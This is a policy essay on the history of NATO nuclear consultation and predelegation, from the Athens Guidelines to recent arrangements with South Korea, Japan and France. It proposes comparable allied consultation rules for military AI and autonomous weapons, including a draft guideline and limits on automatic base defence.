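During the Cold War, NATO's Nuclear Planning Group had no role in deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. That consultation would have taken place in the North Atlantic Council or in the Defence Planning Committee, which did not include France. According to NATO's website, the Council now defers "consultation and decision-making on nuclear issues" to the group. NATO dissolved the Defence Planning Committee in 2010, which may partly explain the change. The group still cannot order or forbid a nuclear strike. Mattelaer, in *Nuclear Sharing and NATO as a ‘Nuclear Alliance’*, notes that this decision rests with the political leaders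 of the nuclear powers.

### The questionnaire that Washington would not answer

The 1968 questionnaire on nuclear consultation was the idea of Manlio Brosio, Stikker's successor. It asked whether the allies should aim for a common judgement and who would make the final decision. It also asked whether a government as well as SACEUR could start consultations, what part the Council and the military authorities would play, and who would carry the allies' views to the nuclear powers. Smaller members hoped the answers would give them a larger voice.

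Every member of the Nuclear Planning Group except the United States replied, and in December they found that they largely agreed. They thought governments should be able to express a view on any proposed use, the Council or the Defence Planning Committee should be the forum, and the secretary general should pass the results to the nuclear powers. The nuclear power would still make the decision, and consultation would not aim at unanimity. These principles required little of Washington, but Canadian and British representatives also suggested that the Council have a veto after the American president had released the weapons. American officials firmly opposed this because NATO would be unable to act if communications broke down or the Council could not meet, and an enemy might try to paralyse the alliance by destroying one channel.

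Brosio told Melvin Laird, the new defence secretary, in February 1969 that even the smallest countries needed to see in advance that they would be heard in a crisis. Laird replied that detailed procedures could "paralyze the decisionmaker", by which he meant the United States, and might tempt the Soviet Union to test NATO's unity. His officials also had a less principled reason for keeping the arrangements loose, which was that they wanted SACEUR and Washington to be able to discuss a nuclear strike without the other allies knowing. They also thought Washington did not have to consult NATO about a formal request from SACEUR unless it had tentatively decided to grant it.

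Laird was right that a single compulsory channel would have been a weakness, but the allies could have had several channels and still written down who would hear about a request and who would reply. Rogers also warned Nixon that allies might interpret the refusal as unwillingness to share vital decisions, and quoted the American ambassador to NATO, who thought that accepting some general principles could "defuse the issue". A White House memorandum to Laird, *Your Memorandum on NATO Consultation for Release of Nuclear Weapons* (1969), records Nixon's approval of a changed position that July.

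The allies eventually got a procedure. According to a British government document of 1983, a NATO commander's request to use nuclear weapons would go to all member governments and to the Council. If time permitted, their views would go to the United States and Britain, which would then announce their decision. American officials had preferred nearly the same sequence in 1969.

### Special weight for the allies most affected

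If every ally has an equal voice, Iceland counts for as much as the country where the bombs will land. In April 1967 West Germany demanded a "special influence" for host countries, and a year later the allies agreed to give "special weight" to the views of those most directly affected. They defined these as:

- the country on or from whose territory forces would use the weapon
- the country that provided the warhead
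- the country that provided or manned the aircraft, missile or gun that would deliver it.

The rule recognised that a country can have a stake in a decision through its territory, its weapons or its soldiers. If German gunners had fired an American shell from West German soil, West Germany would have qualified through both its territory and its troops. But the United States qualified whenever the warhead was American, which was nearly always, so the rule also strengthened the ally that already had the most power. The rule did not quantify "special weight", so a president who heard a German objection and overrode it could truthfully say that he had given it special weight.

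For military AI, the definition would need another category. If a weapon takes off from one country, searches another, and attacks using a third country's radar data, the 1968 wording would cover the first two but not the third. The German constitutional court's reasoning on Ramstein suggests that supplying an essential link can also make a state responsible for an attack, so a country that could be responsible in this way has a good claim to special weight.

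### The guidelines of 1969 and 1986

The Athens Guidelines set out when the allies would consult, but not what nuclear weapons were for. In October 1968 the Nuclear Planning Group asked Britain and West Germany to draft political guidelines on NATO's first use of nuclear weapons. Britain owned such weapons and West Germany would have been the battlefield, so Rogers expected their compromise to fall somewhere in the middle. The two governments disagreed over whether to mention predelegation and whether to limit the weapons' explosive power according to where they would explode.

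According to Kamp's *Basics of a New Nuclear Strategy for NATO* (2025), the group adopted the Provisional Political Guidelines in November 1969. The guidelines treated first use of nuclear weapons mainly as a signal of NATO's resolve, but left open what the alliance should do if the enemy kept advancing. The allies did not agree on that until 1986, in the General Political Guidelines. Kamp concludes that these mostly reflected the European preference for using nuclear weapons as a political signal, whereas American military officers had wanted to use large numbers of them to win battles.

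### Whether the allies changed anything

Kamp's judgment is the best evidence that peacetime bodies gave allies real influence. The allies similarly disagreed about targets. The United States preferred to strike targets in Europe, including on NATO territory, and to avoid Soviet soil for as long as possible. The Europeans wanted strikes on the Soviet Union itself, so that the superpowers could not fight their war entirely in Europe. Kamp reports that Washington gradually gave way and agreed to discuss potential targets regularly with all the partners except France. He gives no example of an ally adding or removing a target.

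Rogers's memorandum is useful because he was reporting privately to the president and had no reason to flatter the allies. It shows that the United States and its allies influenced each other. Some allies asked for predelegated authority to use atomic demolition munitions (small nuclear charges for destroying roads and blocking mountain passes) on their own territory early in a war. Washington refused. West Germany then became noticeably less keen on the weapons after studying how much of Germany they would destroy. The group concluded that first use was "not necessarily in NATO's interest", although no member wanted to give up the option.

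American officials also limited themselves because of how they expected the allies to react. By 1969 they believed they could get general agreement that the nuclear stockpile in Europe exceeded NATO's military needs, but they were reluctant to propose reducing it because Europeans would have taken that as a sign that the American commitment was weakening.

Officials who took part in the group praised it more warmly. In the Commons in May 1969, Denis Healey, the British defence secretary, said it had done more than anything before it to deal with the problems of nuclear control in the alliance (Hansard (1969)). In 2017 Jens Stoltenberg, then NATO's secretary general, gave it part of the credit for reducing the nuclear systems deployed in Europe from eleven in 1971 to one, though the end of the Cold War is a much more likely cause.

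Other evidence suggests that the group's influence was limited. In 1973 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to consult each other urgently whenever there was a risk of nuclear war. Washington discussed the text with Britain but not with all its other allies, and several of them suspected that consultation with Moscow now ranked above consultation with them. American diplomats had to reassure them that the Athens Guidelines still stood.

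The allies therefore seem to have influenced NATO's plans, but nobody can show that they would have influenced a president's decisions in a war. Their gains also lapsed. Kamp writes that NATO ended its standing peacetime nuclear plans in 1999 and has no agreed nuclear strategy, so any new guidelines would have to start from texts that are forty years old and mostly forgotten.

### Newer arrangements with South Korea, Japan and France

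South Korea has gained the most in nuclear consultation since the Cold War. In January 2023 its president, Yoon Suk Yeol, said the country might build its own nuclear weapons if the threat from North Korea grew. In April he and President Biden issued the Washington Declaration, in which South Korea reaffirmed its commitment not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the United States promised to "make every effort to consult" South Korea before using nuclear weapons on the Korean peninsula, and the two countries created a Nuclear Consultative Group. In July 2024 they approved guidelines for the group's work, which includes planning how South Korean conventional forces would support an American nuclear operation, though the American president alone would still decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

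The United States and Japan began regular talks on nuclear deterrence in 2010 and issued their first Guidelines for Extended Deterrence in December 2024. Extended deterrence is the use of American forces, including nuclear ones, to deter attacks on an ally. The two governments said the guidelines strengthen existing procedures for consultation and communication, but they did not publish the text, so outsiders cannot tell whether it contains anything like the three cases of 1962. Japanese press reports said Tokyo would be able to convey its views on American nuclear use through the alliance's standing coordination channel.

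France has long refused to join NATO's nuclear bodies, but it now cooperates more closely with its neighbours on nuclear matters. In the Northwood Declaration of July 2025, France and Britain agreed that their nuclear forces would remain independent but could be coordinated, and set up a joint steering group. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron offered several European countries a part in French nuclear exercises and the chance to host French aircraft temporarily. France and Germany also set up a steering group. Macron insisted that the French president alone would still decide whether to use the weapons.

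None of these allies has a veto. Frühling and O'Neil argue that the form of nuclear cooperation in each alliance depends on the allies' bargaining power and the importance of consensus rather than on the threat they face. South Korea fits this well, since it won its promise soon after its president talked about building a bomb. Mattelaer adds that allies within NATO can gain influence by sharing the burden, for instance by hosting weapons or providing aircraft. An ally that wants influence over military AI might similarly offer data, test ranges or bases, and it should ask for rules in exchange before handing them over.

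### What NATO and the Pentagon have written about AI

NATO adopted six Principles of Responsible Use for military AI in October 2021. The allies committed to keep humans responsible and accountable for their AI, to try to reduce bias, and to make the AI lawful, explainable and traceable, reliable, and governable. The governability principle comes closest to a rule about firing, because it includes the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly.

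A year later the allies agreed to create a Data and AI Review Board, which first met in February 2023. Its members are national experts, and its main early task was to develop a certification standard to help governments and companies show that a system complies with the principles. The board can advise, but it does not approve or inspect members' weapons. It is more like the staff who prepared the Nuclear Planning Group's meetings than the ministers who adopted guidelines.

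The main American text is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The current version dates from January 2023, and Oktenli still cited it as American policy in August 2026. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a standard that official American guidance describes as deliberately flexible. Weapons must also pass demanding tests, and senior officials must review and approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before troops receive them. The directive exempts some categories from this review, such as supervised systems that defend a base or ship against a sudden missile attack, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive it when there is an urgent military need.

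The directive sets a threshold of sorts by specifying which weapons need a senior review. But this determines who inside the Pentagon must approve a weapon, not when the weapon may fire or whether anyone must ask an ally first. Because the directive is about weapons, it barely applies to a planning tool like Maven.

Suppose an American uncrewed vessel patrolling off a host's coast loses its link to its operators, and its software estimates that an approaching boat is 85 percent likely to be hostile. NATO's principles require the vessel to be lawful, reliable and traceable, and the directive requires that its design allow appropriate human judgement. Both describe the qualities that a good system or decision should have, but neither specifies whether the vessel may fire, or whether the host should have had a say in the settings before it sailed. The Athens Guidelines contained no numbers either,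 but they stated how much consultation went with each kind of situation.

Allies could fill these gaps themselves, but their starting points differ. Germany's 2021 coalition agreement rejected lethal weapons that operate entirely without human control and promised to work for an international ban, though that government has since left office. Oktenli notes that NATO expert bodies have worked with the phrase "meaningful human control", which the United States rejects. The ICDS brief argued that American policy is moving further from the shared principles, so more precise rules may become harder to agree on.

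### National authority profiles

Oktenli has made the most specific proposals for allied rules. In the Global Security Review he suggests that each ally publish a national authority profile, a standard declaration of the kinds of attack its systems may carry out at each level of autonomy, the conditions that require a human to review an attack, and the means of recalling a system once an attack is pending. In a later article he adds that allies should declare their thresholds in machine-readable form so that a shared system could apply them.

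He also proposes adding an autonomy annex to talks on extended deterrence, such as those between the United States and Japan. The annex would settle in advance how allies inform each other when an autonomous weapon has opened fire, how they review the incident, and how they "walk back" an engagement that should not have happened. The proposal is modest because most of the annex concerns what happens after the weapon has fired. An annex in the style of Athens would also cover what the allies do beforehand.

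These are one researcher's ideas, and no government appears to have adopted either. Other recent proposals are less specific about when a machine may fire. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, want Britain to introduce mandatory testing and be more transparent about how it uses AI. They also report worries in Westminster that the United States could disable systems on which Britain depends. In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) published guidance urging organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. A 2023 US declaration on military AI, endorsed by more than 50 states, recommends good practice in areas such as training and testing. None of these specifies when one ally must consult another. Such a rule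 might fit in the AI and autonomy partnership that Britain and the United States announced in September 2026.

### Whether published thresholds invite probing

The obvious objection to authority profiles is that an enemy could read them. An enemy that knows one navy's vessels fire on boats that come within 500 metres, and another's within two kilometres, can send its boats as close as 600 metres to the first navy's vessels and learn a great deal without drawing fire. Oktenli warns that an enemy can calibrate provocations to the differences between allies, so it is odd that he proposes publishing them.

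In February 1962 the American secretary of state raised a similar worry with Stikker. He saw a danger in rewriting NATO's political directive because it would affect how the Soviet Union interpreted the alliance's intentions, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. From 1974 NATO studied what to tell an enemy before or after using a nuclear weapon. SACEUR insisted that a general warning should not reveal how NATO would use the weapon. Nearly a decade later the alliance still had no formal procedure for sending such messages.

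Secrecy has limits, however. Instructions that the KGB sent to its stations in February 1983 described NATO's nuclear consultations in detail, and *No Annihilation Without Representation* judges that Soviet knowledge of the procedures was mostly accurate. Moscow misunderstood their purpose, assuming that NATO might consult in order to start a war. An enemy can also discover a machine's threshold by approaching it repeatedly, because software tends to respond to the same approach in the same way. Keeping the threshold secret therefore delays the enemy, perhaps by weeks or months, and the threshold can change in the meantime.

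The objection is convincing for exact distances, time limits and confidence scores, which allies can exchange in secret. It is much weaker for rules about who decides. An enemy gains little from reading that no autonomous weapon will attack targets on land from German soil without German agreement. It might hope to exploit a delay, but it already knows that allies have to talk to each other. Publishing such a rule also reassures voters in the host country, who will not see the classified numbers. The allies made a similar division in 1962, when they announced that they had procedures but kept the three cases secret. I think they could safely have published the cases too.

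Publishing the allies' rules would be more dangerous if they still differed widely, because the enemy would know which ally to provoke. The allies should therefore align their rules before publishing them, or at least agree that a shared system follows the strictest set.

### A draft guideline for autonomous weapons

A guideline that follows the pattern of Athens could be short:

Under the guideline, a commander may activate an autonomous weapon without consulting the host state if the targets are missiles, drones or aircraft already heading for allied territory or forces, but will report to the host within one hour. In an open attack on an ally, the deploying state will consult the host on the search area, the length of the search and the kinds of target before autonomous weapons first attack anything else. If the host has not answered within three hours, commanders may activate the weapons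 only within limits that both governments have already approved. In all other situations, including incidents whose author or purpose is unclear, no one will activate an autonomous weapon from the host's territory without the host's agreement, and silence counts as refusal. The views of the state the weapon leaves, the state it will search and any state whose data it needs will carry special weight, and a government that acts against them will explain its reasons in writing within two days. If the governments disagree about which rule applies, they will follow the strictest one until they have settled the matter. The guideline lapses after two years unless the governments renew it, and the limits approved in advance for an open attack lapse whenever a software change affects how the weapon selects targets.

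The hours and days are placeholders. As at Athens, the promise to consult is firmest where the situation is least clear. The draft drops the phrase "if time permits", which let the nuclear power excuse itself from consulting, and specifies what happens when time runs out. This also partly answers Laird's objection. A broken telephone line would not stop air defence under rule 1, and under rule 2 it would leave commanders with the limits the host had approved earlier. It would block action under rule 3, but no ally is under open attack then, so waiting should do less harm.

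The draft would still leave room for dispute over which countries count as allies. If the United States had wanted to launch autonomous munitions from Fairford against Iranian missile launchers in March 2026, it could have argued that Iran was openly attacking allies, because missiles were falling on Gulf states. Britain could have answered that the Gulf states are not in NATO. Rule 5 would have required British agreement during the dispute, but it would be better for the guideline to list the allies.

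A guideline for an AI decision tool would have to regulate what the tool may propose and how people check its proposals. It might bar the tool from proposing individuals as targets for strikes from the host's territory unless an analyst had identified them first. It might also set a minimum time for checks, shorter during an open attack on an ally. Governments would find these rules harder to agree on than the draft above, because they would first have to reveal how long their officers' checks take now.

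Who drafts the rules also matters. The Anglo-German partnership of 1968 worked because one government owned the weapons and the other would have suffered their effects. Britain is again well placed, since it hosts American bombers and is buying autonomous systems. It could write a first draft with a country such as Germany, which hosts American forces and has been more sceptical of autonomous weapons. Once the two agreed, Britain could take the draft to Washington. NATO's review board could supply the technical definitions, but defence ministers would have to adopt the rules, because only they can commit their forces to follow them.

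## Decisions made too fast for consultation

The strongest objection to using nuclear consultation as a model for military AI is that a machine can find and attack a target before anyone can apply consultation rules written in peacetime. Nuclear planners had the same problem in the 1950s, when they had to fit consultation between the first warning of a Soviet attack and its arrival, and decide what commanders would do if there was no time for it.

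### Two kinds of war

On 23 April 1954 NATO's foreign ministers accepted a Canadian resolution on consultation. Canada wanted members to talk to each other before adopting new policies or plans, especially outside the NATO area. In *NAC Meeting April 23*, Hughes (1954), the American representative on the Council, summarised the American argument that the allies might never meet an emergency if they went through every process of consultation, and that consultation should not be "so heavy and time-consuming" that it prevented timely action.

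Dulles applied this warning to nuclear weapons in a closed session. According to *No Annihilation Without Representation*, he told the allies in the same address that these weapons "must now be treated as in fact having become 'conventional'". If so, the United States had no special reason to consult anyone about them, even when there was time. The argument about speed therefore suited a government that did not want to consult, and it could also suit a commander with a fast targeting system.

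Eisenhower was more careful. He made an exception for a surprise attack like Pearl Harbor, but not for a war that "broke out in, so to speak, normal fashion", in which British views on the bases would count. The State Department (1953) had similarly wanted the president to decide case by case, weighing whether atomic weapons would widen a limited war or cost the United States its allies, but accepted that their use would be virtually automatic after an "atomic Pearl Harbor". Both distinctions depend on how the war starts. A bomber takes just as long to reach its target in either case, but allied governments have had time to form a view if the war has developed over weeks.

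In December 1954 Eisenhower told his senior advisers that if American forces stayed in Europe, they would keep the freedom to use atomic weapons on an American decision when under threat. According to a White House memorandum published by the National Security Archive, he expected that allied governments, after careful study, would leave the Supreme Commander some discretion to act "before consultation could be completed". He advised asking them to consider only a large-scale Soviet attack, because this would make the problem much smaller. Someone would still have to judge whether a war was of that kind.

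The Athens Guidelines called for consultation "time and circumstances permitting", and left the state that wanted to fire to judge whether they allowed it. Canada's advance assurances of 1951 were better in this respect because they depended on a Soviet attack on North America or a NATO member, and both the Canadian and American governments could see whether that had happened. Canada also kept its say over the response to attacks on American forces elsewhere, where the case for war was most open to doubt.

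### What commanders could do without asking

Eisenhower went furthest with predelegation. He approved general guidelines in May 1957 and detailed instructions to his top commanders in late 1959, and Kennedy and Johnson kept them largely unchanged. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, summarised them for Johnson in a 1964 memorandum, which the National Security Archive has published.

Senior commanders could use nuclear weapons on their own authority against military targets in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas, such as approaching bombers or a submarine about to launch missiles. Eisenhower considered this "a very much less serious matter" than other uses because few civilians would be nearby. If the Soviet Union attacked American forces overseas, a commander first had to "make every effort" to reach the president, as far as the survival of his command allowed. If he could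 not reach the president, or faced a catastrophic defeat, he could use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces. He could not automatically strike Soviet territory unless the United States was also under attack.

Wellerstein (2020), in *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, describes further limits in a draft authorisation of February 1957. It ruled out nuclear weapons against minor attacks, restricted their size and number to what was necessary, and required an immediate report to the president. The authority finally granted lasted only until the commander could reach the president or a successor. Eisenhower also resisted delegating it to lower ranks, and remarked in 1958 that giving it to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out".

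For attacks on American forces abroad, the instructions defined the emergency by the size of the attack and did not clearly distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks. The National Security Archive points out that if Warsaw Pact troops had suddenly overwhelmed American forces in West Germany with conventional weapons, the American commander could have started a nuclear war.

Host governments kept some protection, at least on paper. *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's order to the American bomber command, made the authority to defend forces on foreign soil "subject to applicable agreements or understandings, if any" with the government there. The same condition covered retaliation from friendly territory. A host's agreement with Washington was therefore supposed to bind a commander even when he could not reach the president, but the clause did not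 protect a host without an agreement. The Joint Chiefs' equivalent order to the Atlantic commander, *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, also told him to warn crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets.

A host country also could not insist on the condition, because it did not know about the orders, which stayed secret until the early 1980s. In 1958 Dulles feared that the orders would leak and that allies would then try to restrict American nuclear weapons or expel American forces. Eisenhower replied that only six or seven commanders would read them, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody.

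One proposal would have shared this kind of authority openly with an ally. In *Request for Authority to Provide Atomic Weapons for U.K. Air Defense Forces* (1959), Secretary of State Christian Herter and the secretary of defence asked Eisenhower to let British Lightning fighters carry the Genie, an American atomic air-to-air rocket. British pilots might have to fire before a president could release the weapons, so he would authorise their use in advance. American troops would guard the rockets on the ground. The fighters could take off with them only after the RAF had declared an alert and the American commander in Europe had confirmed it. The pilots could fire only at an aircraft that the RAF had declared hostile, again with American confirmation, under rules agreed by both governments. The Lightnings never carried the Genie, so nobody tested the scheme, but it is the closest nuclear precedent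 for defending an allied base with an autonomous weapon.

### What the exercises showed

NATO rehearsed nuclear consultation in war games, and the procedure turned out to be slow. In the WINTEX-75 exercise, commanders sent warnings and requests for nuclear release to the Defence Planning Committee. NATO's senior military advisers commented, the committee discussed the requests, and the secretary general passed the allies' views to the nuclear powers. In London, a mock Cabinet sent instructions to the British ambassador. American officials worried about how long messages took to reach headquarters and the capitals. Commanders were therefore expected to send a warning (a "Whiskey" message) before each release request (a "Romeo" message). By 1982, General Bernard Rogers, then NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe, was describing an even earlier notice meant to "get the political authorities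 thinking in terms of giving this permission".

The exercises are poor evidence of how fast governments could have decided, because many governments hardly took part. West Germany's ambassador to NATO complained after WINTEX-75 that his country had sent senior people and others had not. After WINTEX-77 the Americans noted a tendency to "skip over the complicated procedures and weighty decisions" by which 15 nations would go to war together. No politicians took part in Able Archer 83, which practised the change from conventional to nuclear war. Officers had also learned how to persuade whoever was playing the politicians. A participant in an earlier exercise, Fallex 68, noticed staff working to make the military situation sound desperate enough to win approval.

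Sending a warning ahead of the request would work for AI too. A deploying state usually knows hours beforehand that it may need to switch a base's defences to automatic mode, and it can tell the host government then. The two governments should also rehearse this with the official who would take the real call, because officers who practise only with each other will come to expect approval.

### Seventeen seconds

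If the sensors at an allied base detect a small drone 5 km away, flying at 100 km/h, it will arrive in 180 seconds. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, will cover the same distance in about 17 seconds. The defenders have about 13 seconds if they want to hit the missile at least a kilometre from the base.

Better sensors offer only limited help. Ten minutes' warning of that missile would require detecting it 180 km away. But because of the earth's curvature, a radar on a ten-metre mast cannot detect a missile flying 50 metres above the ground until it is roughly 40 km away, which leaves a little over two minutes. A radar on an aircraft can detect the missile from further away, but few bases have one overhead all the time.

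No government can consent to each engagement at this pace. For a single slow drone, a host officer in the same control room could still object, much as the Lightning scheme required two allies to agree that an aircraft was hostile. If 60 drones arrive together, that officer has three seconds for each. Against the missile, nobody has time to intervene. Predelegation is the fitting precedent, and the limits American planners wrote for nuclear weapons adapt quite well.

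| Limit | Nuclear instructions | Automatic defence of a base |
|---|---|---|
| Place | The upper atmosphere and the high seas; Soviet territory only if the United States was under attack | Airspace within a fixed distance of the base, leaving out civil air routes; never the launch site |
| Type of target | Major attacks only, with no more weapons than necessary | Missiles and drones heading for the base; an officer decides about anything that may have people aboard |
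| Duration | Until the commander could reach the president | While a declared alert lasts; the host can end it |
| Report | Immediately, to the president | Immediately, to both governments, with the sensor record |

The geographic limit matters to the host even when every shot is justified, because wreckage falls on its towns. The limit also separates shooting down a drone, which has to happen within seconds, from attacking whoever launched it. Destroying the launcher may be urgent too, but it can widen the war, so the host should be consulted as usual.

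The limit on target type is the hardest to apply. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait mistook a returning British Tornado for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew. A rule protecting aircraft with people aboard would not by itself have saved them, because the system had misclassified the aircraft. Software will keep to a geographical boundary more reliably than a frightened officer might, but its compliance with every other limit depends on how it classifies what it detects. A host that agrees to automatic defence in advance accepts some rate of such mistakes, so it should learn that rate before it agrees and be able to withdraw its agreement after an accident.

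Allies should not copy the secrecy of Eisenhower's predelegation, because advance permission works as consultation only if the host country helped to write it.

### Plans take days

In *Computer says, "war"*, Erskine and Miller (2026) distinguish two ways AI could affect a state's decision to go to war. An automated self-defence system could in effect start the conflict itself. With decision-support systems, people remain the "final arbiters", but Erskine and Miller worry that leaders will trust software that only imitates judgement and so hand over responsibility for grave decisions. That danger exists even when leaders have plenty of time to decide.

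A military campaign usually leaves some time for allies to consult. Britain had reportedly refused the use of its bases at least nine days before the bombing of Iran began, so Britain and the United States were discussing the operation well before the first day's strikes on a thousand targets. A tool like Maven shortens the steps between an image and a proposed strike. Commanders decide whether to use the time saved to hit more targets or to check each one more carefully.

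NATO is making such a choice now. In October 2026 SACEUR, General Alexus Grynkewich, was drafting a strategy to defeat a Russian attack on the alliance's eastern flank quickly by adding drones and AI to traditional forces, according to The Straits Times' *NATO drafts plan to defeat Russian attack with drones and AI* (2026). NATO has good reason to want speed there, because the Baltic states are small and a slow defence could mean occupation. But he is drafting the plan in peacetime, when allies can still argue about which targets AI may propose and how long people must spend checking them. If they accept a plan that works only at machine speed, they will have little ground to object during a war that there was no time to consult them.

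The best objection is that the enemy also sets the pace. If Russian forces can find an artillery battery and fire on it within five minutes, an allied battery that waits ten for approval may not survive. This is a strong argument about single shots, but it does not apply to questions such as whether to strike inside Russia or target a command post in a city. Those resemble the State Department's 1953 questions about widening the war and losing allies, and faster computers do not make them more urgent.

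Consultation on a campaign should therefore cover the rules that produce the target list, because the list itself may change every few minutes. Oktenli describes NATO's targeting cycle as a deliberate, phased process built around points where a commander decides, and a host could ask to be heard at some of those points. For a mobile launcher that will drive away minutes after firing, the host would have to give permission in advance, as Canada did in 1951.

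### Whether one ally's machine can commit the others

In the Global Security Review, Oktenli warns of "entrapment at machine speed", where AI acts too fast for allies to consult each other. He starts from the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh, where a single sequence could combine a loitering munition that chose its own target, a second strike that a person confirmed, and a decoy that drew out air defences for another autonomous weapon to destroy. In a coalition, each of these systems could belong to a different country with different rules. A cautious ally might learn afterwards that it had taken part in a strike its own rules forbade, and that the enemy held the whole coalition responsible.

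Oktenli argues that a coalition cannot rely on its commander to decide, because autonomy removes the commander's deliberate decision from the sequence. He writes that invoking the commander describes "the slow system autonomy was built to replace".

This answers only a weak version of the reply, because commanders also decide beforehand, through standing rules. A sentry who fires at an intruder does not call a general first, and the general is still responsible for the sentry's orders. Within one country's forces the reply succeeds, since an officer who switches a Patriot battery to automatic has made the decision and can answer for it. It fails in a coalition whose members have never agreed on one set of rules. NATO's members keep their national caveats, and each reserves the right to defend its own forces under its own law. Oktenli is right that the gap exists, but the missing agreement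 causes it more than speed does, since people following different national rules can create the same gap.

On 24 November 2015, Turkish fighters shot down a Russian bomber near the Syrian border. By Turkey's account, the bomber had been in its airspace for 17 seconds. The pilots acted on Turkish rules of engagement, and no other ally had a say. The North Atlantic Council met the same day, expressed solidarity with Turkey and called for calm, and Russia responded with economic sanctions. One case proves little, and Russia might have responded differently. But it shows that an engagement too fast for consultation can still leave allies time to decide how to respond, a decision that Article 5 leaves to each of them.

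The danger is greater if the other side's response is also automatic. Erskine and Miller mention autonomous aircraft or underwater vehicles whose interactions could escalate without anyone intending it. Two groups of these vehicles could exchange several rounds of fire in minutes, and an ally could then be in a conflict that no government had chosen.

Oktenli's proposal that a shared system should follow the strictest ally's rule would help here, provided it keeps his exception for intercepting incoming threats. Without that exception, a base would be undefended against a missile 17 seconds away if one member insisted that an officer approve every shot. Allies could also adopt a further limit from nuclear practice. Under the 1958 *Report to the President and the Prime Minister*, American bombers could take off on warning but could not pass a set line without new orders. Autonomous craft could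 likewise be allowed to manoeuvre, track the enemy and shoot down anything coming at them, but not to attack the vessels or launchers it came from until a person had approved and the allies concerned had had a chance to object.

An enemy could exploit this by firing and relying on the pause. A well-stocked base could probably withstand such an attack, but a ship with six interceptors left could not. Its captain would want an exception to save the ship. Eisenhower's instructions contained one for a commander whose command was about to be lost.

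## Why powerful allies accept limits, and when they do not

The United States owned its nuclear weapons and could have refused every limit its allies proposed, but it accepted some for three reasons. Its bombers and missiles needed allied territory to reach the Soviet Union. Its officials feared that allies who felt powerless would build their own bombs. And governments treated the use of nuclear weapons as an exceptional act that only a president or prime minister could order. Military AI weakens all three reasons, though not equally.

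### Territory that Washington needed

In late April 1954, as French troops were losing the battle of Dien Bien Phu in Indochina, an American planning board discussed whether to use a "new weapon", meaning an atomic bomb, if the United States intervened. Cutler (1954), in *Memorandum by the Special Assistant to the President for National Security Affairs*, recorded that the board asked whether this would alarm Britain and France and affect American air bases overseas. It also asked what the allies and their bases were worth if the allies would cancel the bases for such a reason.

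Allies that hosted American bases could restrain Washington only while it wanted the bases more than it wanted the freedom to act alone. In the 1950s it usually did, because many of its bombers could not reach Soviet targets from the United States without landing or refuelling abroad. Intercontinental missiles and Polaris submarines later reduced its need for the bases. Italy won its right of consent in January 1962, when the Americans still wanted to store warheads there. New Zealand had nothing comparable to offer in 1985, and Washington punished it.

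### Allies who might build their own bombs

According to a State Department record, someone warned Secretary of State John Foster Dulles in the late 1950s that it was dangerous for allies to prefer that each have its own nuclear capability. The speaker thought the treaty restrictions on West Germany only stopped it from making the weapons on its own soil.

The political scientist Richard Betts writes in *Nervous Allies and Trump* (2025) that an independent nuclear force is expensive, may lose an ally its American protection, and tempts an enemy to attack before the force is ready. By his account, South Korea weighed these drawbacks in the 1970s. President Nixon withdrew one of the two American divisions there in 1971, and that year the South Korean president, Park Chung-Hee, secretly ordered a nuclear programme. The Ford administration later shut down the weapons research by putting pressure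 on South Korea and, as a concession, dropping its plan to abolish a joint American and South Korean military organisation. President Carter then announced the withdrawal of the other division, but reversed the decision after much controversy.

South Korea used the same leverage in 2023 to obtain the Washington Declaration. The threat is fairly credible, since surveys that Betts cites found that up to 76 percent of South Koreans favoured a national bomb. Two-thirds of the country's elites opposed one or were unsure, but half of those would change their minds if the United States abandoned the country.

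An ally that talks about building a bomb is usually afraid that the United States will abandon it, so Washington answers with troops, exercises and planning groups. None of these lets the ally stop an American attack. In 1961 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter wrote that joint controls could not assure Europeans that a shared force would fire, or that America's own bombers would not attack. An ally that built its own weapons would still gain no power over the American ones. Betts therefore regards nuclear sharing since the 1960s as a symbolic compromise, though he thinks such symbols matter politically.

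### A weapon that governments treated as exceptional

In April 1954, Dulles claimed that atomic weapons had "become 'conventional'". If that view had prevailed, nuclear weapons would have lost their special treatment, and allies would have had no more claim to a say over them than over artillery.

According to a State Department record, Dulles reported after the December 1953 allied summit in Bermuda that the British and French had shown "very stubborn resistance" to using atomic weapons automatically, even if the communists restarted the Korean War. Winston Churchill wanted the United States to get the agreement of its United Nations allies first, and expected worldwide revulsion if it used the weapons on its own initiative.

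American officials did not treat the weapons as conventional either. Less than a week after Dulles's speech, the planning board wondered whether telling prospective partners about the "new weapon" would frighten them off, a concern that conventional weapons would not have raised. Richard Nixon, then vice president, recalled in his memoirs that Eisenhower told Cutler the next morning that the United States could not use the bomb "unilaterally". But Eisenhower also agreed that they need not mention the bomb to anyone until the allies had accepted joint action.

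The phrase also caused trouble with France. That summer Georges Bidault, who had been France's foreign minister at the NATO meeting, reportedly believed that Dulles had offered France atomic weapons. Dulles replied that American law forbade any such offer and wondered whether Bidault had misunderstood the remark about conventional weapons (Dulles (1954), in *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in France*). He was willing to let a French minister see his statement in confidence, but would not let foreign governments decide how he answered Congress.

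In December 1954, NATO's Council was considering a clause that would leave final decisions on its nuclear plans to member governments. According to a memorandum published by the National Security Archive, Eisenhower agreed that if the clause was adopted, the British and French should be told privately that the United States remained free to act alone when its own forces were threatened.

Dulles's view did not prevail. In 1962, according to *No Annihilation Without Representation*, Washington agreed to consult the Council about using nuclear weapons anywhere in the world, if time permitted. The weapons' destructive power explains much of this, but it had not stopped Dulles from calling them conventional. Allied governments also insisted on treating them as different, and Eisenhower, despite his reservations, partly agreed.

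### The case against a veto, and allies who did not want one

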